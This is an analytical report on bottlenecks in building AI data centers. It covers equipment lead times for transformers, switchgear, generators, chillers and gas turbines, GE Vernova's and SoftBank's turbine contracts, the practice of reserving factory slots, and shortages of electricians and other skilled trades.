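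Data center purchases of electrical equipment are up 80% since 2025, according to Hubbell, a US equipment supplier (Penrod, 2026). Investment in new capacity has been modest by comparison. Wood Mackenzie counted more than $2.6 billion of announced spending on factories for wire, switchgear and breakers, but almost $1.7 billion of it was for wire. Some suppliers have already sold nearly all their switchgear output through 2028, according to The Next Web. China supplies about 30% of US imports in some categories of transformers and switchgear, so a trade dispute could quickly lengthen lead times.

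Apart from transformers, large generators have the longest queue. Their lead time in the Americas rose from 60–70 weeks in 2024 to 100–105 weeks in 2025. If output was flat, the queue formula implies that orders exceeded it by roughly 70% in that period. The lead time has held steady since, which suggests that orders now roughly match output, but the backlog isn't shrinking.

Only a few companies, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce, make the 2 to 3 MW diesel engines that data centers use. Each engine block starts as a heavy iron casting that few foundries can pour, and the maker has to test the finished generator under load before shipping it. Linesight sees limited room for lead times to improve soon, even though more than 80% of suppliers of equipment with long lead times are investing in new or larger factories.

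Batteries normally arrive as part of a UPS, and the table gives the lead time for the whole system. China supplies over 40% of US battery imports, according to Tom's Hardware, which makes the cells the part most exposed to tariffs. Generators and batteries probably delay the largest AI campuses less than conventional data centers, because AI campuses now install less backup equipment.

### Chillers and coolant units

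A typical chiller takes well under a year to arrive. Linesight attributes the fairly stable supply to a diverse set of factories. In the Americas, mechanical equipment took about 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in early 2026. Building shells usually take longer to construct, so a chiller ordered when construction starts should rarely delay the project.

There is still a queue because factories that used to supply office towers and hospitals now get orders for dozens of identical machines at once, according to Resident, a lifestyle magazine. Lead times for cooling modules that arrive with pumps and pipes already installed rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 in 2025. These modules take more factory labor, and demand for them has grown as builders move work off site. A developer may still save time overall if the module shortens installation by more than six weeks.

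New suppliers are entering the US market. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) announced in October that its chiller with a cooling capacity of about 10 MW had received the certifications needed for commercial sale there. One Abilene building, with 103 MW of IT power, would need about eleven of these chillers to meet all its cooling needs, not counting spares.

Linesight doesn't give a separate lead time for coolant distribution units. Suppliers of these units have to meet the chip companies' requirements for flow, pressure and temperature. McKinsey reports that data center designs now change at least once a year, and that each change can force manufacturers to redesign and requalify their equipment. A developer who orders early may therefore get a unit that doesn't suit the chips that arrive later.

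### Which waits are easing

Waits for large transformers have probably stopped growing. Wood Mackenzie's average US lead time fell by 10 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and Rystad Energy said in May 2026 that peak waits could ease within 12 months. Buyers in Europe still wait more than three years for high-voltage units, according to the November 2026 survey, and Schierenbeck said in January that the gap between demand and supply was "not really closing."

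Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortfall of power transformers to shrink from 7,373 units in 2025 to 1,106 in 2030. Part of the improvement comes from new factories and part from weaker demand, as the US phases out tax credits for wind and solar projects that would have needed transformers.

Lead times seem to have improved most clearly for distribution transformers, falling in the US from about two years in 2024 to 30 weeks by mid-2025. However, much of the improvement has been in pole-mounted units. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* explains that utilities stockpiled these units in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered fewer.

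Data centers mostly need three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which stand on the ground and serve large buildings. The average wait for these rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects a small surplus of pole-mounted transformers by 2030, but expects the shortfall of three-phase pad-mounted ones to grow from 27,546 units to 43,731.

Lead times for standard switchgear and UPS systems are improving modestly in the Americas but remain longer than before 2024. Linesight expects suppliers' new capacity to relieve some of the pressure in late 2026 and 2027.

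## Gas turbine order backlogs

Large gas turbines now take about as long to arrive as the slowest transformers. AI campuses often depend on gas turbines for electricity, either at a utility's power plant or on site. Delays at Meta's Prometheus campus, for example, came mostly from the gas plants that power it.

Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, wrote in March 2026 that large gas turbines take more than five years from order to delivery and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months. The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site, cites his figures and a report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two partners announced in October. That report also gives more than five years for some large turbines. The article also cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025.

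### Large-frame, industrial and aeroderivative turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin rows of blades, which turn a generator. The machines come in three classes:

- Large-frame turbines, also known as heavy-duty turbines, run mostly in utility power plants. One machine can produce several hundred megawatts, and many plants add a steam turbine that runs on the exhaust heat.
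- Industrial turbines are smaller land-based machines, common in factories and on pipelines. Many produce less than 20 MW.
- Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines that manufacturers have adapted to run on the ground. They usually produce tens of megawatts and start quickly.

Large-frame turbines take longer to arrive than smaller ones, partly because only a few suppliers in the world can make their biggest parts. They also take longer to install. In July 2026 Scott Strazik, chief executive of the largest turbine maker, GE Vernova (2026), compared an aeroderivative turbine with a heavy-duty one that ships 24 months later. The aeroderivative could be running six months after it ships, while the heavy-duty turbine could need 18 months on site, so the aeroderivative would supply electricity three years earlier. Some customers use aeroderivatives as temporary power until their large turbines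 are ready.

Orders for small turbines have grown faster than orders for large ones. By Noble's count, buyers worldwide ordered 846 turbines totaling 100.3 GW in 2025, up from 399 turbines totaling 58.2 GW in 2024. The average size fell from 146 MW to 119 MW. The Oak Ridge report gives a similar 2025 total of about 103 GW.

Data centers account for part of this shift. In POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, Noble and an EPRI colleague say that data centers compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW but typically not for large-frame ones. GE Vernova's contracts suggest that data centers now buy large-frame turbines too. About 20% of the 116 GW it had under contract in June, or roughly 23 GW, was for data centers. Supplying all of that with 50 MW aeroderivatives would take about 460 of them, but GE Vernova booked only 61 in the second quarter,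 which an analyst on its earnings call considered a heavy quarter for aeroderivatives.

### GE Vernova's contracts

GE Vernova counts firm orders as backlog. It separately counts slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory schedule for customers who have paid a deposit but aren't ready to order.

The table gives both in gigawatts. The earlier figures come from the transcript *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a GE Vernova (2026) conference talk in March and the July call. The September 2026 total comes from GE Vernova's October 2026 results.

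| End of | Firm orders | Reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | – | – | about 132 to 137 |
| December 2027 (forecast) | at least 90 | about 60 | at least 150 |

Both forecasts are based on what Strazik said at a Goldman Sachs conference on December 3, 2026, according to a machine-written report by MarketBeat (2026), a stock market site. He expected GE Vernova to sign contracts for 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter. Adding that to 122 GW and subtracting about 5 GW of shipments gives 132 to 137 GW.

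News reports often use "backlog" for a total that includes more than firm orders. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) uses the word this way, and fewer than half of those gigawatts were firm orders.

GE Vernova also reports a backlog in dollars, which covers more than gas turbines. It stood at $197 billion in September 2026, and Strazik expects at least $250 billion by the end of 2027. In June, when the figure was $176 billion, half of it was for servicing machines and another $41 billion was for grid equipment such as transformers and switchgear. The remaining $47 billion included wind turbines as well as gas turbines. Reservations don't count toward the dollar backlog until they become orders, and higher prices raise it without adding any turbines.

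### How long GE Vernova is sold out

GE Vernova expects to have at least 150 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of 2027 and plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030. At that rate, 150 GW would take five years to build, from 2028 to 2032, which matches CEO Scott Strazik's statement that the company would effectively be sold out through 2032.

The factories won't reach 30 GW a year until 2030, so the table uses the planned output of 24 GW for 2028 and assumes the midpoint, 27 GW, for 2029.

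| Year | Output (GW) | Left to deliver at year-end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 24 | 126 |
| 2029 | 27 | 99 |
| 2030 | 30 | 69 |
| 2031 | 30 | 39 |
| 2032 | 30 | 9 |

On this schedule, GE Vernova would still have 9 GW to deliver in 2033, so the claim holds even with the slower start.

A buyer who signs in December 2026 may do somewhat better, because the company is still selling a few slots for 2030 and 2031 and several for 2032. The wait for shipment would be three to five years or more, and a large turbine could need another 18 months before it produces power. Strazik said in July that heavy-duty turbines shipping in 2030 and 2031 would start running in 2032 and 2033. A developer who wants new large turbines running when the first building opens would therefore have to contract for them years before clearing the land.

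### Prices

New gas contracts cost 10% to 20% more in December 2026 than at the end of 2025 on a comparable basis, according to Strazik. In July, GE Vernova had reported a price rise of more than 20% for orders in the first half of the year. Part of that rise came from selling more aeroderivatives, which raised the average price per kilowatt.

Noble gives a much steeper increase, from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, but his figures probably cover whole power plants rather than turbines alone. At most $47 billion of GE Vernova's June backlog could be for gas turbines, which works out to less than $900 per kilowatt across its 53 GW of firm orders. Even if new turbines cost 20% more than that, they would account for only about a third of Noble's $3,000.

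### Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Siemens Energy

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had a backlog of 35 GW of large-frame turbines in August 2026 (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). It plans to double its manufacturing capacity. The best comparison is probably GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders, which also include smaller turbines.

Nieboer's *Gas Turbines Are Getting Hard to Find* put GE Vernova's share of the gas turbine market at about 50% in early 2025 and Siemens Energy's at about 28%. Siemens Energy was then planning to raise its capacity by 30%, and delivery dates for large-frame turbines already stretched into 2029 and 2030. Those figures are nearly two years old, and Siemens Energy's queue may well be longer now, since the company announced record results for fiscal 2026 in November, according to Windtech International's *Siemens Energy reports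 record fiscal 2026 results* (2026).

Data centers buy a small share of these turbines directly. Mitsubishi executives said that utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of the company's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025, which leaves at most 6% for data center companies (Penrod (2026), in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). Data centers' share is 20% at GE Vernova. Both figures probably understate AI's share of demand, because turbines that utilities order to supply new data centers are counted as utility orders.

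### What slows factory expansion

GE Vernova raised its gas turbine output from about 3 GW to 5 GW a quarter in the third quarter of 2026. It had installed 325 new machines in its turbine factories by July, with about 400 due by the end of the year. Chief executive Scott Strazik said in December that the company would have installed about 80% of the equipment it needs for 30 GW a year by the end of 2027. New machines usually take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output.

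Turbine makers also rely on outside suppliers for the parts that are hardest to make. The EPRI experts named rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest section of the turbine as the main bottlenecks. The rotor is the heavy shaft that carries the blades, and only a few companies can forge one for a large turbine. Many of them already supply several turbine makers, so a maker that signs up another forging company may only shift the shortage to another maker. Makers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and installed those parts on site later, which lets the rest of construction continue.

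Turbine blades are hard to make because the gas that hits them is hotter than the melting point of their metal, as Decouple's *The Gas Turbine* explains. Internal cooling channels and protective coatings help them survive. In the most advanced turbines, each blade is cast as a single crystal, and a new supplier must complete a long qualification process before a turbine maker will use its blades.

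MD&A, a Mitsubishi-owned company that makes replacement rotors for two older GE turbine models, started from nothing in the early 2010s. It bought turbines that had never run and spent about a decade copying the parts and finding factories that could make them, according to POWER's *MD&A Positions Itself as Alternative Source*.

Overhauling old turbines requires the same parts as building new ones. US power companies installed 600 to 700 large GE 7FA turbines between 2000 and 2004. The manufacturer limits their rotors to 144,000 hours of operation (about 16 years of continuous use) or 5,000 starts, and many are now reaching that limit. The Oak Ridge report also notes that overhauling turbines from around 2000 adds work to an already stretched supply chain.

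Metals are probably a smaller problem than casting and forging. Participants at a spring 2026 Oak Ridge workshop on innovations in materials and manufacturing listed cobalt, yttrium, hafnium, rhenium and tungsten carbide as materials of concern (ORNL, 2026). Turbine makers helped organize the workshop, so its list of problems partly reflects what the industry would like help with. The EPRI experts think raw materials are generally available but that competition, particularly from battery makers for cobalt, raises their cost.

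Skilled workers are also scarce. The workshop's participants reported shortages in precision casting, coatings and repair engineering. GE Vernova added about 800 production workers in roughly the first nine months of 2025. It hired them early so they could train beside experienced staff, which meant paying them before the new output began.

Turbine makers have been cautious about adding capacity, presumably because of what followed the boom of 2000 to 2004, which POWER calls a "bubble". In early 2025 Strazik told investors that GE Vernova didn't foresee going beyond 20 GW a year. By July 2026 it planned to reach 30 GW, but it chose to expand inside its existing buildings and use customers' down payments, which limits its losses if demand falls. Strazik also expects GE Vernova to need some of the new capacity in the 2030s to service the turbines it is selling now.

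### New suppliers

The shortage has attracted companies that had sold few or no large turbines in the US. Italy's Ansaldo Energia returned to the US market in 2026, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). South Korea's Doosan Enerbility shipped its first gas turbine to the US, a DGT6-300H, and reported 12 US contracts, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. If each machine produces 300 to 400 MW, the 12 contracts come to about 4 GW, or 3% of what GE Vernova has under contract.

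Suppliers of small turbines can add capacity sooner. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that Siemens Energy will supply 119 cores of its SGT-400 industrial turbine, about 14 MW each, to Dynamis, which builds them into mobile power units. Deliveries start in 2027. The order totals about 1.7 GW, enough for one or two large campuses.

Developers who build off-grid still face the shortage. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that off-grid and temporary power systems need many of the same scarce components as grid-connected plants, especially for generation. Building off-grid may still save time on permits or the grid connection.

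### Whether orders are near a peak

On the July earnings call, two analysts asked Strazik whether 2026 would be the peak year for gas turbine orders. He answered that the gigawatts under contract would keep growing through 2027, and he gave a similar answer in December. But the total under contract can grow while new orders fall, as long as GE Vernova signs contracts for more gigawatts than it ships.

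GE Vernova's numbers suggest this could happen in 2027. It signed contracts for about 20 GW in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and about 11 GW in the third, based on the change in its total plus its shipments. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reported the slowdown. Another 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter would bring new contracts for the year to about 66 to 71 GW. The 2025 figure was roughly 50 GW, according to the quarterly figures in GE Vernova's December 2025 investor update. To reach a total of 150 GW at the end of 2027 while shipping 20 GW that year, it would need 33 to 38 GW of new contracts, about half of the 2026 amount.

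However, 150 GW is a minimum, and GE Vernova has easily beaten its forecasts before. Its goal in January 2026 was about 100 GW, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and it reached that by the end of March. If it beats the 2027 figure by a similar margin, 30 GW or more, new contracts would roughly match those of 2026.

Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, argues that data centers are not the only source of growth in electricity demand, and he expects the effect to be "limited" if some of the projected demand never appears. GE Vernova's contracts give this view some support, as they cover about 100 customers in 26 countries. But utilities also plan around data centers, so a fall in AI spending would probably affect some of their orders too.

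Reservations are the least certain part of the total. GE Vernova turns one into an order only when the customer has a realistic schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor, and some customers may never get that far. Most are unlikely to withdraw without good reason, since many have paid deposits of 20% to 25%. Large single buyers are another risk. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has ordered just under 8 GW for one site in Ohio. Strazik said in December that the project was going ahead and GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the contract's value.

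Investors are also unsure how long the boom will last. According to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026), Bernstein analysts were debating in October whether GE Vernova could keep generating so much cash, since much of it came from changes in working capital, which include customer deposits.

As with transformers, a peak in orders wouldn't shorten the wait unless new contracts also fell below output. At GE Vernova's planned output, clearing its contracts would have taken 3.2 years in September 2025 and 4.8 years in September 2026. At the end of 2027 it would take about 5.3 years, even if new contracts halve during that year. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that turbine lead times would start to drop by 2027 as new factory capacity opens. GE Vernova's figures suggest longer waits for its own turbines, although the average lead time could still fall if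 smaller makers expand faster.

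## Reserving factory slots and stockpiling equipment

Because the waits are so long, developers often pay for equipment before they know where it will go. They buy ahead in four main ways:

- A slot reservation is a paid claim on a future place in a factory's schedule.
- A firm order is a binding contract to buy a specific machine at an agreed price.
- A multi-site framework agreement sets prices and delivery terms, and sometimes a minimum quantity, for equipment that the buyer will assign to several projects later.
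- Holding stock means buying finished equipment and storing it until a project needs it.

The table gives the usual terms, though they vary a lot between contracts.

| Method | What the buyer pays | When it binds | Cost of cancelling | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot reservation | A deposit, often 20% to 25% for gas turbines | The deposit at signing, the purchase only when it becomes an order | The deposit, sometimes with fees | Mostly the buyer; the maker may have to refill the slot |
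| Firm order | Installments up to delivery | At signing | Money already paid, plus termination charges that usually grow as work proceeds | The buyer if the project changes, the maker if its costs rise |
| Framework agreement | Sometimes a reservation fee, then the price of each order | At signing for any minimum quantity, otherwise order by order | A payment for any shortfall below the minimum | Shared, depending on the minimum |
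| Holding stock | The full price, plus storage | At purchase | The difference between the purchase price and the resale price | The buyer |

A reservation can also carry a price. GE Vernova said in its *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026) that its margins would improve as it converted higher-priced reservations into orders.

The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Managing Execution Risk In Data Center And Infrastructure Projects* (2026), advises buyers who stockpile equipment to settle who pays for storage and insurance, who bears the loss if something is damaged, and when the warranty starts. If the warranty starts at delivery, part of it may run out while the equipment is in a warehouse.

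### Ordering before there is a site or a contractor

Developers ordinarily let their main contractor buy the large equipment. But if the equipment takes longer to arrive than the building takes to put up, waiting to order it until a contractor is chosen delays the opening. Kelley Drye advises owners who buy early to make sure they can transfer the purchase contract to whoever ends up building or owning the project.

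Blue Energy, a nuclear power developer, reserved two large GE Vernova turbines in May 2026 for delivery to a site in Texas in 2029, according to Blue Energy (2026). It won't make its final investment decision until 2027. Blue Energy announced in August that the turbines are supposed to supply about 1 GW to a nearby data center in 2030.

Resident magazine reports that developers also reserve chillers before finishing the construction drawings, and sometimes before they have all the approvals for a site. Some sign framework agreements that cover several future campuses. The magazine doesn't name any of these developers, so it's hard to judge how common the practice is.

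Buying equipment before knowing which site will use it only works if it will fit wherever it goes. Developers who build several campuses therefore often use one standard cooling plant design, with the same machine sizes and pipe layouts, so they can send a chiller to whichever campus is ready first. Custom-made substation transformers are harder to move between projects.

### How earlier purchases make a project look fast

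Build times measured from land clearing exclude any earlier wait for equipment. Suppose two developers each need a transformer that takes 29.5 months to arrive, 2 months to install and 3 months to test. Their buildings are identical and ready for testing 13 months after land clearing. Developer A orders its transformer on the day it clears its land, while developer B orders 20 months before clearing its land.

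| Months after land clearing | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer arrives | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| Transformer installed | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| Building ready for tests | 13 | 13 |
| Site opens | 34.5 | 16 |
| Time from transformer order to opening | 34.5 | 36 |

Developer B can report a build time of 16 months, less than half of A's, even though B took slightly longer from its first order to opening. A customer who arrives on the day of land clearing does wait less time with B. But the shorter build time doesn't show that B's crews build faster, and B couldn't repeat the 16 months at its next site without another early order.

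Abilene's existing substation gave that project a similar head start.

### SoftBank's turbines for Ohio

SoftBank is the best-documented case of buying ahead. Its subsidiary SB Energy plans 9.2 GW of gas generation and a 10 GW data center campus on federal land in Pike County, Ohio, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (March 2026).

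SoftBank began reserving turbines before that announcement, but accounts of the date differ. *SoftBank* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, summarizes The Wall Street Journal's reporting and gives late 2025. UA.News' *SoftBank loses over $3bn on gas turbine orders*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, puts the start at about two years ago. *“赌徒”孙正义，弃牌了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates the first payments to April 2025, but that may only be when SoftBank's accounting year starts.

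Much of the rest of the project came later. OpenAI's 10-year lease on an Ohio data center that SB Energy will build came in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). In October, PJM, the regional grid operator, was still only planning to study the project, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*.

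SoftBank reserved more than 13 GW of turbines and cancelled part of that in 2026. 凤凰网 reports that it cut nearly 30% of its equipment reservations and orders. If that share applies to gigawatts, SoftBank cancelled about 4 GW and kept about 9 GW, which is close to what the Ohio plant needs. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* gives the impression that it cancelled all 13 GW.

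EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) gives the figures from SoftBank's filing:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid for power equipment by September 30, 2026 | $9.48 billion |
| Non-refundable advances lost | $2.85 billion |
| Contract changes and settlements | $0.88 billion |
| Total loss | $3.73 billion |
| Possible rebates on future purchases, over 10 years | up to $2.1 billion |

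Cutting about 30% of the equipment therefore cost SoftBank 39% of what it had paid. Changes and settlements cost it another 31 cents for every dollar of lost advances. The rebates depend on future purchases and other conditions, and SoftBank didn't count them as an asset because it couldn't determine their value.

The loss is too large to be an ordinary turbine deposit. At $900 per kilowatt, roughly the highest average price possible for GE Vernova's firm orders, 4 GW of turbines would cost $3.6 billion and a 25% deposit would be $0.9 billion. SoftBank lost three times that in advances alone. It probably paid a much larger share up front or also cancelled orders for other power equipment.

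MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova's contract for slightly under 8 GW at the Ohio site is still in place, with more than half already paid, and that the construction firm Kiewit will build the plant. Shipments won't increase much until 2028 and 2029, and GE Vernova doesn't expect to record significant revenue from the contract for about another 18 months. SoftBank will need other suppliers for the rest of the 9.2 GW, and Strazik declined to discuss its arrangements with them.

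凤凰网 cites a Financial Times report that SB Energy booked about 170 GE Vernova turbines for roughly $10 billion. If this is the same contract, GE Vernova has already received more than $5 billion. The turbines would average about 47 MW each, so many would have to be small rather than large-frame machines.

The Standard's *SoftBank books US$7 billion quarterly loss on US data center hit* (2026) reports that SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had bought equipment before settling its long-term specifications because competition for it was so intense. The changed specifications are a better explanation for the loss than the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, to which Lee links the change of plan in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. SoftBank booked the loss for a period that ended on September 30, about five weeks before the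 vote.

A few days before the results, Elon Musk claimed that SoftBank was defaulting on its turbine orders, which SoftBank denied. A buyer that cancels as its contract allows and pays the cancellation charges hasn't defaulted, though the supplier still loses the order.

### How buying ahead affects other buyers

Reserving more equipment than needed can make sense for an individual buyer, but it disadvantages those behind it in the queue. Peter Gardett, chief executive of the energy firm Noreva, told TechCrunch that SB Energy effectively had to reserve more turbines than it needed in order to get them sooner, according to UA.News.

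At GE Vernova's planned 2028 output of 24 GW, the Ohio contract alone takes up four months of production. If the 4 GW that SoftBank apparently didn't need had also been in GE Vernova's schedule, later buyers would have waited another two months while the company built those turbines. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the cancelled equipment was GE Vernova's.

Utilities are at a disadvantage in reserving factory slots. A regulated utility generally has to justify its spending to a state regulator before it can charge customers for it, so it can't easily risk a deposit on turbines it may not need. Small developers also struggle to risk deposits, because they have less cash.

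Duplicate orders also make demand look larger than it is, because one campus can appear in the backlogs of two or three suppliers. A factory owner who expands to meet all the orders could end up with too much capacity when buyers cancel the extra ones.

Cancellations alone probably wouldn't cause a glut of large gas turbines soon. If every customer with a GE Vernova reservation cut it by 30%, as SoftBank reportedly did, the company would lose about 19 GW of the 63 GW reserved in June. That is about eight months of its planned 2029 output, and its queue is several years long. The risk is greater for chillers and standard switchgear, whose makers have much shorter queues.

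Equipment can also become unsuitable for the project before it arrives. Once a developer commits to a chiller's model and capacity, the rest of the cooling design has to fit it, and Resident notes that a later change in rack density can force expensive revisions.

### Whether deposits filter out weak orders

Turbine makers argue that their order books are reliable because customers have paid deposits. Those deposits, together with GE Vernova's check on each customer's schedule, surely keep out buyers who have no money or only a vague plan.

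SoftBank had plenty of money and a real project, and it still reserved more than it needed. A 25% deposit on 1 GW of turbines at $900 per kilowatt is about $225 million. The Ohio plant's 9.2 GW should cost $33 billion, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, so the deposit is about 6% of the cost of the power plant, and an even smaller share if the computers are included. A developer who expects a late power plant to cost more than the deposit will pay for extra slots. Deposits also can't filter out a buyer who misjudges its needs.

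Deposits protect the maker quite well. When a buyer cancels, the maker keeps the money and can resell the slot, perhaps at a higher price, as a UBS note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Could Be First Shoe To Drop* (2026) suggested after SoftBank's announcement. GE Vernova's turbine capacity under contract grew from 116 to 122 gigawatts in the quarter when SoftBank booked its loss, so its new sales exceeded any cancellations.

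This protection depends on other buyers wanting the slot. If AI spending fell sharply, many customers would cancel at once and few buyers would replace them. JPMorgan's analyst, also quoted by Freedom Bunker, thought GE Vernova could redirect equipment to other customers but said the cancellations raised serious questions about the spending commitments behind the AI boom. SoftBank's case is one cancellation during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of how well deposits would protect the makers in a slump.

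### Chips without buildings

Companies can also receive chips before they have anywhere to run them. On the BG2 podcast in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was now short of finished buildings with power rather than chips, and that chips could sit in inventory as a result.

Microsoft has since opened more buildings at its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which has probably relieved some of the shortage. But The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that local permitting delays have made the future of a Microsoft project in Michigan uncertain.

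The wider industry still had the problem in October 2026. The Week quotes Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant's warning that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centers. First-time developers are building almost half of the US data center pipeline, and Goldman Sachs estimated that only 50% of planned capacity might be built in the near term. In New Mexico, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, meant to protect a company from liability for events outside its control, after state regulators blocked a gas pipeline to its Project Jupiter campus. None of this evidence measures how many chips are idle. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal found it curious that chipmakers hadn't raised the alarm. One possible reason is that they can't tell how much is being built.

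Chips are worse to stockpile than electrical equipment because they lose value much faster. A transformer can run for decades, so storing one for six months costs little beyond interest and rent. If a company expects to replace a chip after five years, six months in a warehouse uses up a tenth of that time. A developer unsure of its opening date therefore has good reason to buy transformers early and take delivery of chips as late as it can.

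## Electricians and other skilled trades

Developers can't stockpile electricians' labor the way they can store transformers until a site is ready. Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of US construction firms, while 29% reported delays from electrical equipment. Only 28% of the firms had worked on a data center in the past year, but those firms also named the availability of workers or subcontractors as a challenge more often than anything else.

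Contractors may notice labor problems more than power problems, because the wait for a utility often happens before they arrive. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* reports that 56% of 400 data center specialists surveyed by the project management company Turner & Townsend named access to electricity as a significant obstacle.

### Which trades work at each stage

| Stage | Main trades | Typical work |
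|---|---|---|
| Site work | Heavy equipment operators, pipelayers | Leveling the ground, laying underground pipes and cable ducts |
| Shell | Concrete workers, ironworkers, carpenters, roofers | Foundations, frame, walls and roof |
| Electrical fit-out | Electricians | Switchgear, transformers, batteries and the cables to the racks |
| Mechanical fit-out | Pipefitters, welders, plumbers, cooling technicians | Coolant and water pipes, pumps and chillers |
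| Controls | Controls technicians | Sensors and software that monitor and run the power and cooling |
| Commissioning | Commissioning technicians, with electricians and pipefitters | Testing each system, then all of them together |

Each trade depends on the one before it, and many work in the same rooms. Mondaq's *Delay Claims In Data Centre Construction* lists handovers between trades as a common cause of delay, especially when the groundwork and structure finish late and the fit-out crews can't start.

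Electrical work is the largest share of construction costs. Turner & Townsend's 2025 cost index, as summarized by ConstructConnect, puts electrical systems at 48% to 54% of costs, mechanical systems at 22% to 33% and the shell at 9% to 14%. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the electricians' union IBEW, puts the electrical subcontractor's share of the budget at 45% to 70%. Both ranges for electrical work include expensive equipment as well as wages. SemiAnalysis estimates that electricians account for 30% to 40% of the hours worked.

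Electricians have so much to do because they connect and test every piece of equipment between the substation and the chip, including the spares.

### Labor hours per megawatt

The most useful estimate, from *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, is about 5 person-years of skilled labor per megawatt of new data center capacity, including about 1,800 electrician-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, 5 person-years is 10,000 hours, so electricians would do 18% of the work. If their share is instead 30% to 40%, as SemiAnalysis estimates, the same total implies 3,000 to 4,000 electrician-hours per megawatt. The true figure could be anywhere from 1,800 to 4,000.

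Suppose 200 electricians work 50-hour weeks on a 100 MW building, about the size of one building at Abilene. If the work takes 1,800 labor hours per megawatt, they need 18 weeks. If 42 of them leave at the start, the rest need almost 23 weeks, and the opening slips by nearly five weeks if the electrical work is on the critical path. At 4,000 hours per megawatt, the full crew needs 40 weeks. To finish within the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes between a finished roof and first operation, the contractor would need about 170 electricians at 1,800 hours per megawatt and 370 at 4,000.

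The same method gives a rough estimate of the workforce for a whole campus. Chmura, a labor market research firm, cites a different rule from a workforce study, a peak of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt. The table applies both methods to the facility power and build times of two campuses, using Epoch AI's default factor of 1.2 to convert Hyperion's IT power to facility power.

| Campus | Facility power | Build time | Average workforce (CSIS rate) | Peak workforce (Chmura's range) |
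|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | about 1,150 MW | 29 months | about 2,400 | 800 to 2,300 |
| Hyperion, first phase | about 1,960 MW | 36 months | about 3,300 | 1,400 to 3,900 |

The two rules conflict at Abilene because one gives a peak lower than the other's average. Chmura's range assumes 18 to 36 months per building, and a faster project needs more people at once. CNBC's reporting fits the higher estimate better. According to IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人*, a summary on a Chinese technology site, CNBC found that thousands of construction workers had moved to Abilene. Some of them may work on other data centers nearby.

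A campus that builds its own power plant needs far more labor. CSIS uses 6 person-years per megawatt for new generation, so a data center with a plant of equal size would take 11 person-years per megawatt instead of 5.

### Why labor has a lead time

An electrical apprenticeship in the US usually lasts four or five years, longer than the wait for most transformers. Someone who starts training when a developer clears the land will probably qualify after the campus opens. Retirements make this worse, since about a fifth of electricians are over 55 (Associated Builders and Contractors, *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, 2026).

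In the meantime, developers compete for existing electricians. Many of these workers travel from project to project, and trailer camps and temporary housing have grown around Abilene to accommodate them. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) describes the result as a housing crisis in its headline. SemiAnalysis models this competition state by state, and the number of workers available to a project in one state depends on how much developers are building in the others.

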